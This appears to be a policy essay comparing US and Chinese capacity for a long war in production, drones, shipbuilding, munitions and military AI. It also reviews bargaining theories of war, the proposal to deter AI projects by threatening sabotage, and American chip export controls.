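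Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. The quantities needed are small by industrial standards. If an FPV drone carries a 180-watt-hour battery, ten million drones need 1.8 gigawatt-hours, about as much as 30,000 electric cars. One large car-battery plant makes far more than that in a year, although drones need cells that release their energy faster. The lack of steady orders for costlier non-Chinese parts is probably a bigger obstacle than factory size.

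Raw materials are harder to replace. According to American Affairs, China accounts for 55 percent of the world's steel, 59 percent of its synthetic graphite, used in batteries, and 88 percent of its rare earths, used in the magnets in electric motors. These figures are rough. The same article puts China's share of gallium, a metal used in electronics, at 38 percent, while the Stimson Center says Chinese companies supply almost all of it. China has already used such materials as leverage, and its exports of germanium, another chip material, to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Japan has spent about 15 years reducing its dependence on Chinese minerals.

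### Ships

The most quoted statistic in this debate is that China has 232 times America's shipbuilding capacity. Trevithick (2023), in *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China’s 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity*, traced it to a US Office of Naval Intelligence briefing slide. The slide lists Chinese capacity as about 23.25 million gross tons and American capacity as less than 100,000, and the ratio of those figures is 232.

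The Navy confirmed that the slide was genuine but said it was not a thorough study of Chinese commercial shipbuilding. Most of the Chinese tonnage is cargo ships and tankers, and it is unclear how much American commercial capacity the office counted, so the ratio doesn't mean that China can build 232 warships for each American one. An American admiral estimated in 2025 that China builds 3.3 warships for each American one, according to American Affairs.

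The slide also projects that China's fleet will grow from 355 ships in 2020 to 475 in 2035, while America's will grow from 296 to between 305 and 317. Ship counts favour China because they ignore size, and American warships are larger on average. But China's warships are newer. About 70 percent date from after 2010, compared with about 25 percent of America's, according to CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*.

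Commercial shipbuilding capacity matters in a long war because the same yards can repair damaged warships and replace sunken cargo ships. According to the slide, China has more than 50 dry docks that could hold an aircraft carrier. The US Navy has struggled with repairs even in peacetime. In November 2022, 18 of its 50 attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it, compared with a target of no more than a fifth.

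Allies make the biggest difference in shipbuilding. The U.S. Naval Institute's *United States Must Improve Its Shipbuilding Capacity* put China's share of the world market in early 2024 at 46.59 percent, compared with 29.24 percent for South Korea, 17.25 percent for Japan and 0.13 percent for the United States. Together the three allies had 46.62 percent, almost the same as China. Counting all three together assumes that South Korea and Japan would both join the war and that their shipyards, which are close to China, would survive it.

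### Munitions in a war over Taiwan

In war games about Taiwan and other conflicts, forces often run out of long-range precision weapons within days, according to CSIS's *Industrial Roadblocks* (2025). American Affairs says days or weeks. Both estimates predate the Iran war, which used up a third or more of America's Tomahawks and stealth cruise missiles, so the remaining stock would run out sooner.

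It can make sense for the United States to use up its best missiles in the first days, because an invasion fleet is most vulnerable while it crosses the Taiwan Strait. If those missiles sank enough ships to stop the landing, having few left might not matter. The danger is that China would keep fighting after the first attempt failed, while the United States waited years for new missiles.

China would also use up missiles, but the war games don't establish how long its stocks would last, and nobody outside its government knows. CSIS says that China now produces key munitions far faster than the United States, but gives no numbers. It also suggests that as much as half of China's manufacturing could serve military purposes.

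Missile production rises slowly after new orders because a supply chain can have ten or more levels, and the company that assembles the missile may not know who makes the smallest parts. One missing part can stop the assembly line. CSIS therefore recommends building up stocks in peacetime.

### Electricity, and the competition for engines

China has a large advantage in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States and adds hundreds of gigawatts of capacity a year. Its AI chips need little of this. If Huawei's chips were as efficient as Nvidia's H100, which uses about 1.4 kilowatts in a data centre, including cooling, Huawei's output for 2026 would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. Bruegel cites estimates that Huawei's systems use two to four times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same work, but even at four times the total would be about 5 gigawatts. China has too few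 chips to make full use of its electricity advantage, while American companies can get chips but often have to wait for power.

Steckler reports that grid limits and local opposition have stalled some American data centre projects. Technology companies are therefore buying generators in bulk, which puts them in competition with arms makers. Blue Water Autonomy, a startup that builds crewless ships, told Steckler that it competes with data centre builders for Caterpillar's production lines, because the same engines power ships and generators. Some electronic parts for its motors come from only two or three suppliers worldwide, and often none of them are American.

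Competition from data centres slows weapons production now but could help in a long war. If demand from data centres leads Caterpillar to expand, the government could later direct the additional engines to ships. Within weeks of Pearl Harbor, Washington set up a board with the power to redirect American industry. A similar board could redirect engines but not grid connections.

### American attempts to build cheap weapons

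The Pentagon has launched several programs to fix its weakness in cheap weapons. Replicator, begun in 2023, was supposed to deliver several thousand attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each. One Switchblade costs about as much as 200 FPV drones at $500 each.

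Officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The program had no budget of its own, so it depended on the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services picked the drones, and some members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition.

Drone Dominance, a later program, offers more than $1 billion in contracts through competitions between manufacturers. SkyFall, a Ukrainian company with a British partner, won the first phase with a fibre-optic drone that scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The judges considered speed of production and ease of use. If the Pentagon spent $1 billion on drones at $2,000 each, it would get 500,000, or about three weeks of Ukrainian output. The US Army's separate SkyFoundry program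 aims to make and buy millions of drones within two to three years.

Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that to benefit from drones, the Pentagon would have to change its doctrine, training, organisation and facilities as well as buy them. Replicator, for instance, sent drones to units without guidance on how to fight with them.

The most successful example is LUCAS, a one-way attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. The manufacturer, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and American forces used the drone in combat less than a year later. SpektreWorks may have had as few as 15 employees. The program shows that the Pentagon can move quickly when a design is simple and already proven.

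The LUCAS drone is not yet evidence that the United States can build long-range drones in large numbers. If each LUCAS cost $50,000, about as much as a Shahed costs Iran, $30 million would buy at most 600. Russia ordered more than 100,000 long-range drones for 2026, so that would equal about two days of Russian supply.

### Turning weapons into fighting power

A country can own a weapon for years without learning to use it well. In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, how quickly a military adopts an invention depends on how much it costs and how much the organisation has to change. Small drones are cheap, so the harder part for a rich state is changing its units, careers and tactics, which is often most difficult for a military that has succeeded with its existing ones.

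The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the term "innovation fallacy" for the mistake of judging a country's strength by whether it invents a technology first. He argues that countries gain a transformative military advantage by spreading a technology widely, which can take much longer than inventing it.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses drones as a case study to identify eight barriers to this kind of spread in the American military. The table gives an example of each barrier and how Steckler expects a total war with an equal power to affect it.

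| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best detection models that run on small devices do about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | The Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test | Resistance until the consequences become clear |
| Bureaucracy | Replicator split one drone between two offices | Much faster decisions |
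| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Most obstacles disappear |
| Industry | Ship builders compete with data centres for engines | More output, but wages stay high and some parts stay unavailable |
| Testing | A robotic helicopter needed six years between its first flight and clearance for operations | Faster tests with minimum safety standards |
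| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis delayed an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat | Still slow and complicated |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some delay as long as people approve attacks |

The Army's attempt to pair drones with Apache attack helicopters shows how several barriers can combine. In Iraq in 2006, an experimental unit that paired them raised its success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, according to its commander. The Army later chose an older drone, the Shadow, which took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could. Some units deployed without their Shadows. The Army kept the program until 2025 anyway, partly because officers who reported success were more likely to be promoted than those who reported problems.

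Steckler wants to keep some barriers. Testing keeps weapons that fail from reaching soldiers, and the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by almost 74 percent in 2025. Steckler's evidence comes from interviews, past programs and personal experience, so it can't show which barrier causes the longest delay. It also covers only the American military, which could be slow and still be faster than its opponent.

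### China's difficulties with military AI

Chinese military writers describe several of the same problems. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) reviews more than 100 articles that Chinese military journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. Most were about using AI to find and strike targets faster or to manage supplies.

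China lacks realistic data for training models, especially on air combat and underwater operations. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so unlike Ukraine, it can't train models on its own recent combat. Chinese researchers propose collecting more data from exercises, generating artificial data and using smaller models that need fewer examples. China may also be learning from Russia, which CSIS says has shared information on how Chinese equipment performed in Ukraine.

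Officers' skills are another problem for the Chinese military, which has a standard phrase, the "five incapables", for officers who struggle with tasks such as judging a situation, making their own decisions and handling surprises. Software that produces several options still needs an officer who can choose between them. Some writers worry that AI would make officers' judgment worse by hiding information that doesn't fit its patterns. Others worry that enemies could plant false data or attack the power plants and computing centres that AI needs.

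Wang and colleagues point out that these articles may not reflect what Chinese units actually do. Researchers may emphasise problems they hope to get money to solve. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which used 59 articles from 2020 to 2022, also warns that the two militaries are hard to compare directly.

Experts disagree about whether China or the United States will spread AI through its military faster. Steckler thinks China has invested in the ways of doing this that the United States finds hardest. But Ding has argued that, in the wider economy, China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. China's military can borrow from civilian industry. Chinese factories already use AI to manage stock, and some military units report using similar systems in their warehouses. Neither military has used these systems to fight an equal, so any ranking of the two is largely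 a guess.

### What takes months, what takes years, and what allies add

A country at war could convert some civilian capacity to military use within months. It could move data centres to military work almost immediately, and drone companies could change their software within days. Ukraine has cut its approval time for new drones and ground robots from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Assembling small drones takes little equipment, so output can rise quickly as long as parts are available, and China has the advantage because it makes the parts.

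Shipyards, power lines, mines, and factories for chips and complex missiles take years to build. Training people also takes time. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a new FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective, while the US Army's main drone course lasts three weeks. The first F-16 fighters reached Ukraine 15 months after Washington agreed in May 2023 to send them, and they took several more months to have a clear effect.

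The Second World War is an encouraging precedent for American production, but the United States had two years to prepare while others fought. Even then, it rushed some weapons into use. The B-29 bomber entered production before testing was complete, and engine trouble destroyed more B-29s than the enemy did.

Allies can shorten some of these delays because their factories already exist. South Korea and Japan have the shipyards, Taiwan and South Korea make the chips and memory, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Ukraine has the most experience with cheap drones. China can also draw on partners. North Korea has sent Russia millions of shells and at least 100 ballistic missiles. In 2025 the American command in the Pacific said China had provided 70 percent of the machine tools and 90 percent of the older chips that Russia needed to rebuild its arms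 industry.

Allied factories help only if the front holds until their output arrives. Early in the Russian invasion, foreign weapons sustained Ukraine more than its own industry did. If the United States ran out of missiles in the first weeks of a war with China, no ally would have a large enough stock to resupply it.

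## Would a contest of production or of autonomy make war more likely?

Governments can roughly forecast how a long war would end if factories and stocks decide it, but the forecast is much harder to make if software on the weapons does. A contest of production looks safer in one respect, because a government that expects to lose has a reason not to start a war. However, a government that can make such forecasts can also foresee its own decline, and it may want to fight before the decline begins.

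### When strength lies in factories

Shipyards, power stations and chip plants are large, slow to build and visible from orbit, which should make war less likely. A puzzle from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) helps explain why. War destroys things, so there is almost always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, yet wars still happen. If two governments agree that one has a 70 percent chance of winning a disputed territory, and war would cost each of them 5 percent of its value, any division that gives the stronger side between 65 and 75 percent leaves both better off than a war.

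Governments can miss such a settlement because each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff. Factory output is harder to bluff about than most things, but resolve stays hidden. Fearon mentions that Japanese leaders in 1941 misjudged how willing the United States was to fight a long war in the Pacific. They attacked even though America's industrial lead was no secret.

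### Why a declining state might fight now

Two governments that agree about their strength can still go to war if the balance between them is changing. Suppose a state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 40 percent chance later, because its rival's industry is growing faster. By going to war, each side would lose the equivalent of 5 percent of what they are fighting over.

War today is worth 60 − 5, or 55 percent, to the declining state. Once the balance has shifted, the rising state could get 55 percent by fighting, so it would never concede more than 45. It might promise more today, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was stronger, so the declining state does better by fighting now. This is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a permanent settlement that gave the declining state 60 percent, but the rising state can't commit to keeping it.

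In Fearon's argument, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, whether or not it fears an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, even if Russia never invaded. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

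Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that, in general, bargaining fails if power shifts in a single step by more than the bargaining surplus and both sides care enough about the future. The surplus is what the two sides save by not fighting, which equals the whole minus the sum of what each could get by fighting today. In the example, the surplus is 100 − 55 − 35, or 10 points, and the shift is 20. The table varies the example.

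| Case | What war now is worth to the declining state | Most the rival would concede later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls from 60 to 40 percent, war costs each side 5 percent | 55 | 45 |
| Same, but the chance falls only to 50 percent | 55 | 55 |
| Chance falls to 40 percent, war costs each side 12 percent | 48 | 52 |
| Chance falls to 40 percent, war costs each side 2 percent | 58 | 42 |

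War makes sense for the declining state in the first and last cases. When war is cheaper, a smaller shift in power can start one.

### When concessions can close the gap

The rising state can pay in advance, but it may not be able to pay enough if the whole shift in power arrives next year. Suppose the disputed territory yields an income every year, and both governments value each year's income 5 percent less than the year before, so that this year's income is 5 percent of the total value. The rising state could hand over all of this year's income and 45 percent of the income from then on, but that is worth only about 48 percent of the total, well short of 55.

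If the shift is spread evenly over four years, the rival could give the declining state all the income for those four years and 45 percent afterwards. That is worth slightly more than 55 percent, so the declining state has no reason to attack. It also has no reason to take the income and attack later, because its chance of winning keeps falling. If the rival conceded each year only enough to prevent an attack, the shift would have to take about nine years to avoid war.

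Industrial strength usually changes at about this pace or more slowly. The American naval intelligence projection of China's fleet growth covers 15 years. Monteiro notes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that large, rapid shifts caused by economic growth alone are rare.

Munitions stocks can change faster. The United States is temporarily weaker because it needs three years or more to replace the interceptors and cruise missiles it fired at Iran. A Chinese government that had already decided to take Taiwan by force might see that as a reason to act early. Nobody can convert missile stocks into a chance of winning, so the comparison with the four years in the example is only rough. Still, both sides can see the shortage and know when it will end, and in theory such conditions make war more likely.

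The rising state can also limit its own growth. In the table's second case, holding the shift to 10 points is just enough to remove the reason for war. Fearon interprets the European custom of "compensation" this way. A power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their incentive to attack. A modern equivalent might be a cap on missile production, though a government that accepted one would want to be sure its rival had no hidden stocks.

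Declining states also have options short of war. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state that is unsure whether its rival is hostile responds with limited containment. A hostile rival then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour is more believable. Preventive war is then rational only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals conflict, and their conflict over Taiwan is fairly well known.

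### When strength lies in software

Satellites can photograph a drone factory but not the software on the drones. Because of their software, two drones with the same motors and camera may differ fivefold in how often they reach a target, and an army can load the better software the night before an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI sits in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors could verify limits only by looking deep into a country's economic and military secrets.

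Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that such secrecy can lead to war. Most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack before the new weapons are ready, which deters the state from investing and preserves peace. If the investment is hidden, a state may be tempted to complete it in secret and present its rival with the result. Knowing this, the rival may attack without firm evidence that a programme exists.

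This is the best theoretical reason to think that a contest of autonomy is more dangerous than a contest of production. But software only improves what existing weapons can do, so a rival that can count the drones can still put a loose upper bound on how much they could surprise it.

Hidden quality also produces honest disagreement about who would win. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. If Russia had put its own chances at 90 percent, and each side had stood to lose the equivalent of 5 percent of the stakes by fighting, Russia would have demanded at least 85 percent of the stakes and Japan at least 45, so no settlement could have satisfied both. Fearon explains that Japan didn't tell the Russians about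 its strength because they would not have believed a boast, and a convincing explanation would have exposed the plan. The same problem arises with software, since showing a rival how a swarm beats its defences helps the rival repair them.

### Surprise and speed

An advantage in striking first can remove every stable settlement. Suppose two equal states would each win 56 percent of the time by attacking first and 44 percent of the time if attacked. If each would also lose the equivalent of 5 percent of the stake by fighting, each can expect 51 percent from attacking first. A stable settlement would have to give each side at least that much, or 102 percent in total. Both would still prefer peace to war, but neither can trust the other to wait.

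Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 overestimated that advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage mostly narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve.

It is also unclear whether autonomy favours the attacker. At the front in Ukraine, drones have made it very dangerous to cross open ground. If attackers won only 44 percent of the time, each state could get 39 percent by attacking, which would leave 22 points to bargain over instead of 10. Long-range drones may instead favour the attacker, because aircraft parked on a known airfield are easy targets for whoever launches first. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, expects AI to alter the balance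 between offence and defence and to increase instability if governments manage it badly.

Speed also creates a danger that weapons could start a fight nobody chose. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. People checked each one and ruled it out. Suppose a future border defence had as many false alarms over the same period but responded automatically, with a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly opening fire each time. The chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 11 percent. If the other side's system also responded automatically, there might be no time to explain the mistake by telephone before it fired back.

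*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an extreme case in which governments write their red lines into the software of drone fleets, partly to look tough in negotiations. One fleet crosses a line, the other counterattacks too strongly and crosses a more serious one, and leaders can't stop the escalation without seeming weak. The paper presents this scenario as a possibility to avoid, and it is not evidence that such a war is likely. No two armies have yet faced each other with fleets of this kind, and people still choose the targets in Ukraine.

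Paul Scharre of CNAS, a former US Army Ranger, expects competition to eventually push people out of battlefield decisions. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he describes a "battlefield singularity", when war becomes too fast for human thought, but puts it decades away. He is especially worried about AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, which must always work when a leader gives the order and must never work without one.

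A government can prevent some of this by deciding which responses to automate. A ship's gun such as the Phalanx has to fire at incoming missiles automatically, but the ship can usually wait a few minutes before firing back at their launch site. An army is most tempted to automate the decision to fire back as well when it expects to lose its launchers in those minutes.

### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

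Governments might also start more wars if they lost machines instead of soldiers. This follows from the commitment problem, because when both sides expect to lose less in a war, they gain less by settling. If each side's expected losses fell from 5 percent of the stake to 2 percent, the bargaining surplus would shrink from 10 percent of the stake to 4 percent, and a much smaller shift in power could lead to war.

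However, replacing soldiers with drones reduces military deaths but not the other harms of war. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz hurt ordinary people regardless of who or what did the fighting. Drones can also make a war last longer, because neither side runs out of people willing to serve. They probably increase the likelihood of war most for small interventions far from home, where the deaths of its own soldiers are the main thing a government has to explain to voters.

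### An arms race or an ordinary security dilemma

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) disputes the common description of military competition in AI as an arms race. According to Scharre, military spending on AI was well below the abnormal growth rates that define an arms race, and AI is a general technology rather than a weapon that rivals can count. Scharre saw an ordinary security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours become less safe and arm in response, and everybody ends up less secure.

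The distinction affects the remedy. Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises two forms of the dilemma that the political scientist Robert Jervis described. In one, each state prefers to arm whatever the others do, so promises of restraint are worthless without enforcement. In the other, each state prefers restraint as long as it expects the others to show it too, so reassurance can work. Governments often assume the first form when they talk about AI. A Lawfare critique of the idea that the race must be won at any price points out that the competition has no finish line.

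Scharre's evidence on spending is now old. The Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". Ukraine and Russia have multiplied their drone output several times, despite international talks on autonomous weapons. But both countries are at war and would be expected to arm as fast as they can, so their output is weak evidence of how rivals at peace behave.

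Scharre's warning about testing has held up better. Officials who believe they are in a race, even if there is none, may cut corners on testing and field weapons that fail in unexpected ways. The Pentagon's recent cuts to its testing staff are consistent with this warning, though Scharre wrote before they happened.

### Taiwan's chip plants

Great powers have long fought over sources of military strength, and the factories that make AI chips are among the most concentrated of these. If computing power decided wars, an enemy could do more damage by closing a few plants in Taiwan than by sinking a fleet.

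Dependence on Taiwan's chip plants could make war either less or more likely. China and the United States would both suffer if the plants stopped, which gives both a reason for caution, though China's reason is weakening as it turns to its own factories. Seizing the plants intact would be difficult, and they would still need machines and parts from abroad. Stopping them would be much easier. American dependence should fall as TSMC builds plants in Arizona, so a Chinese government that wanted to use this leverage would have more of it now than in ten years. That gives China another reason to act sooner, although it is hard to believe that chips alone would drive a decision that put so much else at risk for its leadership.

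Powell's work suggests why a compromise over the chip plants would be difficult. When two states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. The states can still avoid war if power shifts smoothly with each concession, but bargaining can collapse if one small concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, shifts it abruptly. If war would cost a tenth of the stake in total, that concession would have to change the chance of winning by about 11 percentage points. Giving up a handful of chip plants might have that effect, but only if advanced chips mattered that much to the outcome of a war.

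### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang applied similar reasoning to data centres, proposing a strategy they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others with a vastly superior AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every government would expect this, none would try. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because it could not survive the retaliation.

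*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating responses, from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or the chip supply chain. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it. These conditions are close to those in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a state forgoes a visible investment because it would invite an attack. Large training runs may meet them, since a data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide.

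Critics doubt that the conditions would last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies and governments made their projects very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and has argued with two co-authors that governments might lack the foresight to act against a racing rival in time, in which case the threat would not be credible until it was needed.

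*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply in AI Frontiers, argues that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since a bid for permanent dominance could itself count as an act of war. It adds that spies and military hackers already prepare such operations routinely, so governments would need no unusual foresight.

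The reply is convincing about the preparations but less so about the outcome. Hacking a rival's training run happens in secret and might only delay it. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf show that the buildings are vulnerable, but Iran was already at war. Leaders would also have to recognise when a rival was about to pull ahead, and they might easily strike over a project that was years from success or would never work.

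A deeper objection is that a lead in AI may not give one state the dominance that the proposal is meant to prevent. Fearon, in the 2025 collection, argues that even a much more capable AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. A perfect first strike would need a huge number of steps to go right at once, and nobody could test it. The defender could add decoys, choose its plans at random, disconnect its command system from outside networks, or smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities. In terms of the earlier example, nuclear weapons make war so destructive that a shift in power is no longer worth fighting over. Fearon worries more that advanced AI would help small groups make biological or other weapons.

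This argument is strong for invasion and conquest but weaker for places for which neither government would risk its own cities, and Taiwan may be one. It also assumes that leaders will see things Fearon's way. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter as much as its actual abilities, so a false belief that the rival was close to disarming them could still provoke an attack. Sarah Kreps expects the greatest danger during a long period before anybody knows what the technology can do, so she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety.

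Some alternatives to threatening sabotage would make attacks on AI projects less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as missile submarines made it pointless to try to disarm the Cold War superpowers. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A state can build resilience on its own, but doing so would undermine deterrence by sabotage, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, so a government has to choose between the two.

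### How smaller wars feed the rivalry

Great powers may also be drawn into war by conflicts elsewhere. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) examines how civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving only one great power could raise the risk of war between great powers as AI improves. It describes direct escalation as a product of four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers back opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often diplomacy fails to relieve that pressure.

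They give no numbers for the product, but an invented example shows that the success rate of diplomacy matters most. The example has ten smaller wars in a decade, with great powers on opposite sides in 30 percent of them and serious escalation in a tenth of those. If diplomacy succeeds 95 percent of the time, the chance of a great-power war is about 1.5 percent. If it succeeds 80 percent of the time, the chance is about 6 percent for the same smaller wars.

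The Cold War is the main evidence on whether diplomacy can manage the risk of escalation. It produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk of direct war was high but successfully managed. Leaders had hours to decide, direct lines of communication and some distance from their proxies. Autonomous weapons and faked video could erode all three. Kempkey and colleagues' current examples include the South China Sea, where Chinese ships harass those of the Philippines, an American treaty ally, and Sudan, where at least six outside states support one side or another. They also cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power committed itself to defend an ally. In 24 of them, the adversary escalated anyway.

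AI-equipped proxies also make it cheaper and easier to intervene without admitting it. That could draw great powers into more wars, but secrecy can restrain escalation. Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 without a wider confrontation, and the crisis with the West came when it invaded openly. Kempkey and colleagues think such proxies are somewhat likely to raise the risk of great-power war, but that the increase may be small.

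Smaller wars can also do indirect damage by breaking up alliances and filling the news with false reports. Military governments in the Sahel, for example, expelled French troops and turned to Russian paramilitaries. In 2024 researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since their records began in 1946. There is stronger reason to think these effects worsen relations between great powers than to think they worsen them much, partly because AI tools could also help verify what is real.

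The third pathway is the most relevant to production and autonomy. Countries test weapons in wars such as Ukraine's, and what they learn spreads. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now exchange designs, parts and battlefield lessons. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that makes Shahed-type drones, and Iran has given the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon designs improved through use in Ukraine. If leaders conclude from these wars that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons are decisive, each will feel pressure to outproduce rivals.

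Kempkey and colleagues consider it almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They consider it an open question whether this makes a great-power war more likely. Arms races have been most dangerous between established rivals like China and the United States. But Ukraine's experience so far suggests that cheap drones help the defender, and states that expect an attack to fail are less likely to start one.

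All of these ratings give the direction of a change, not its size, and they are judgements based on historical cases and other people's research. The paper doesn't estimate the risk of great-power war from other causes, so it can't show what share of the danger comes from smaller wars. Its clearest practical implication is that protecting the means of calming a crisis, such as direct lines between governments and time for people to decide, would help against several of these dangers at once.

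## Can controls on AI chips limit military AI?

Governments have often tried to slow a rival's weapons programme by withholding something it needs, such as enriched uranium. Since 2022 the United States has taken this approach to AI by restricting sales of the most powerful chips to China, on the theory that a country without them will struggle to build the most capable models. Drone guidance needs so little computing power that these rules barely affect it. The rules could matter much more for cyber operations and research.

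### Why chips became the point of control

Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting AI chips and data centres. Tim Hwang wrote about the idea in 2018, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for it in detail. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Chips are easier to control than the other two because each chip can be in only one place and a seller can refuse to ship it. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model without taking the original from its owner.

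Large training runs are also hard to hide. The Abilene site has the equivalent of 255,000 H100s. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, that many H100s would draw about 360 megawatts, roughly as much as 300,000 American homes. Officials can count chips and multiply by their speed to estimate how large a model the owner could train. Few companies can do the hardest steps of production, so a handful of governments can control the supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

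Sastry and colleagues suggest several ways to govern the computing power used for AI. Cloud companies could report customers who train very large models, and an international registry could track who owns which chips. Manufacturers could limit how many chips can work together, or build chips that refuse a very large training run unless several parties approve it. Many of these ideas still need basic research, and the co-authors disagreed about which were desirable.

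The paper defines AI chips as powerful data-centre chips, recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, and says that specialised military AI probably needs other kinds of control. It therefore does not claim that chip controls would stop guided drones.

### How American controls have changed

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules set limits on a chip's total speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The exchange speed matters because a large training run splits one model across thousands of chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for China whose slower links kept it just inside the limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s. In October 2023 the department extended the licence requirement to the H800.

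The Biden administration went further in January 2025, in its last days in office, with a worldwide "diffusion" framework. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, rivals could buy none, and most other countries got quotas. The framework also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework, citing the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomatic relations.

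It later loosened the rules for China too. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and pay the US government 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A January 2026 rule provided for case-by-case review of such sales. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s in China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from weaker chips.

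Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy by using data centres in other countries over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

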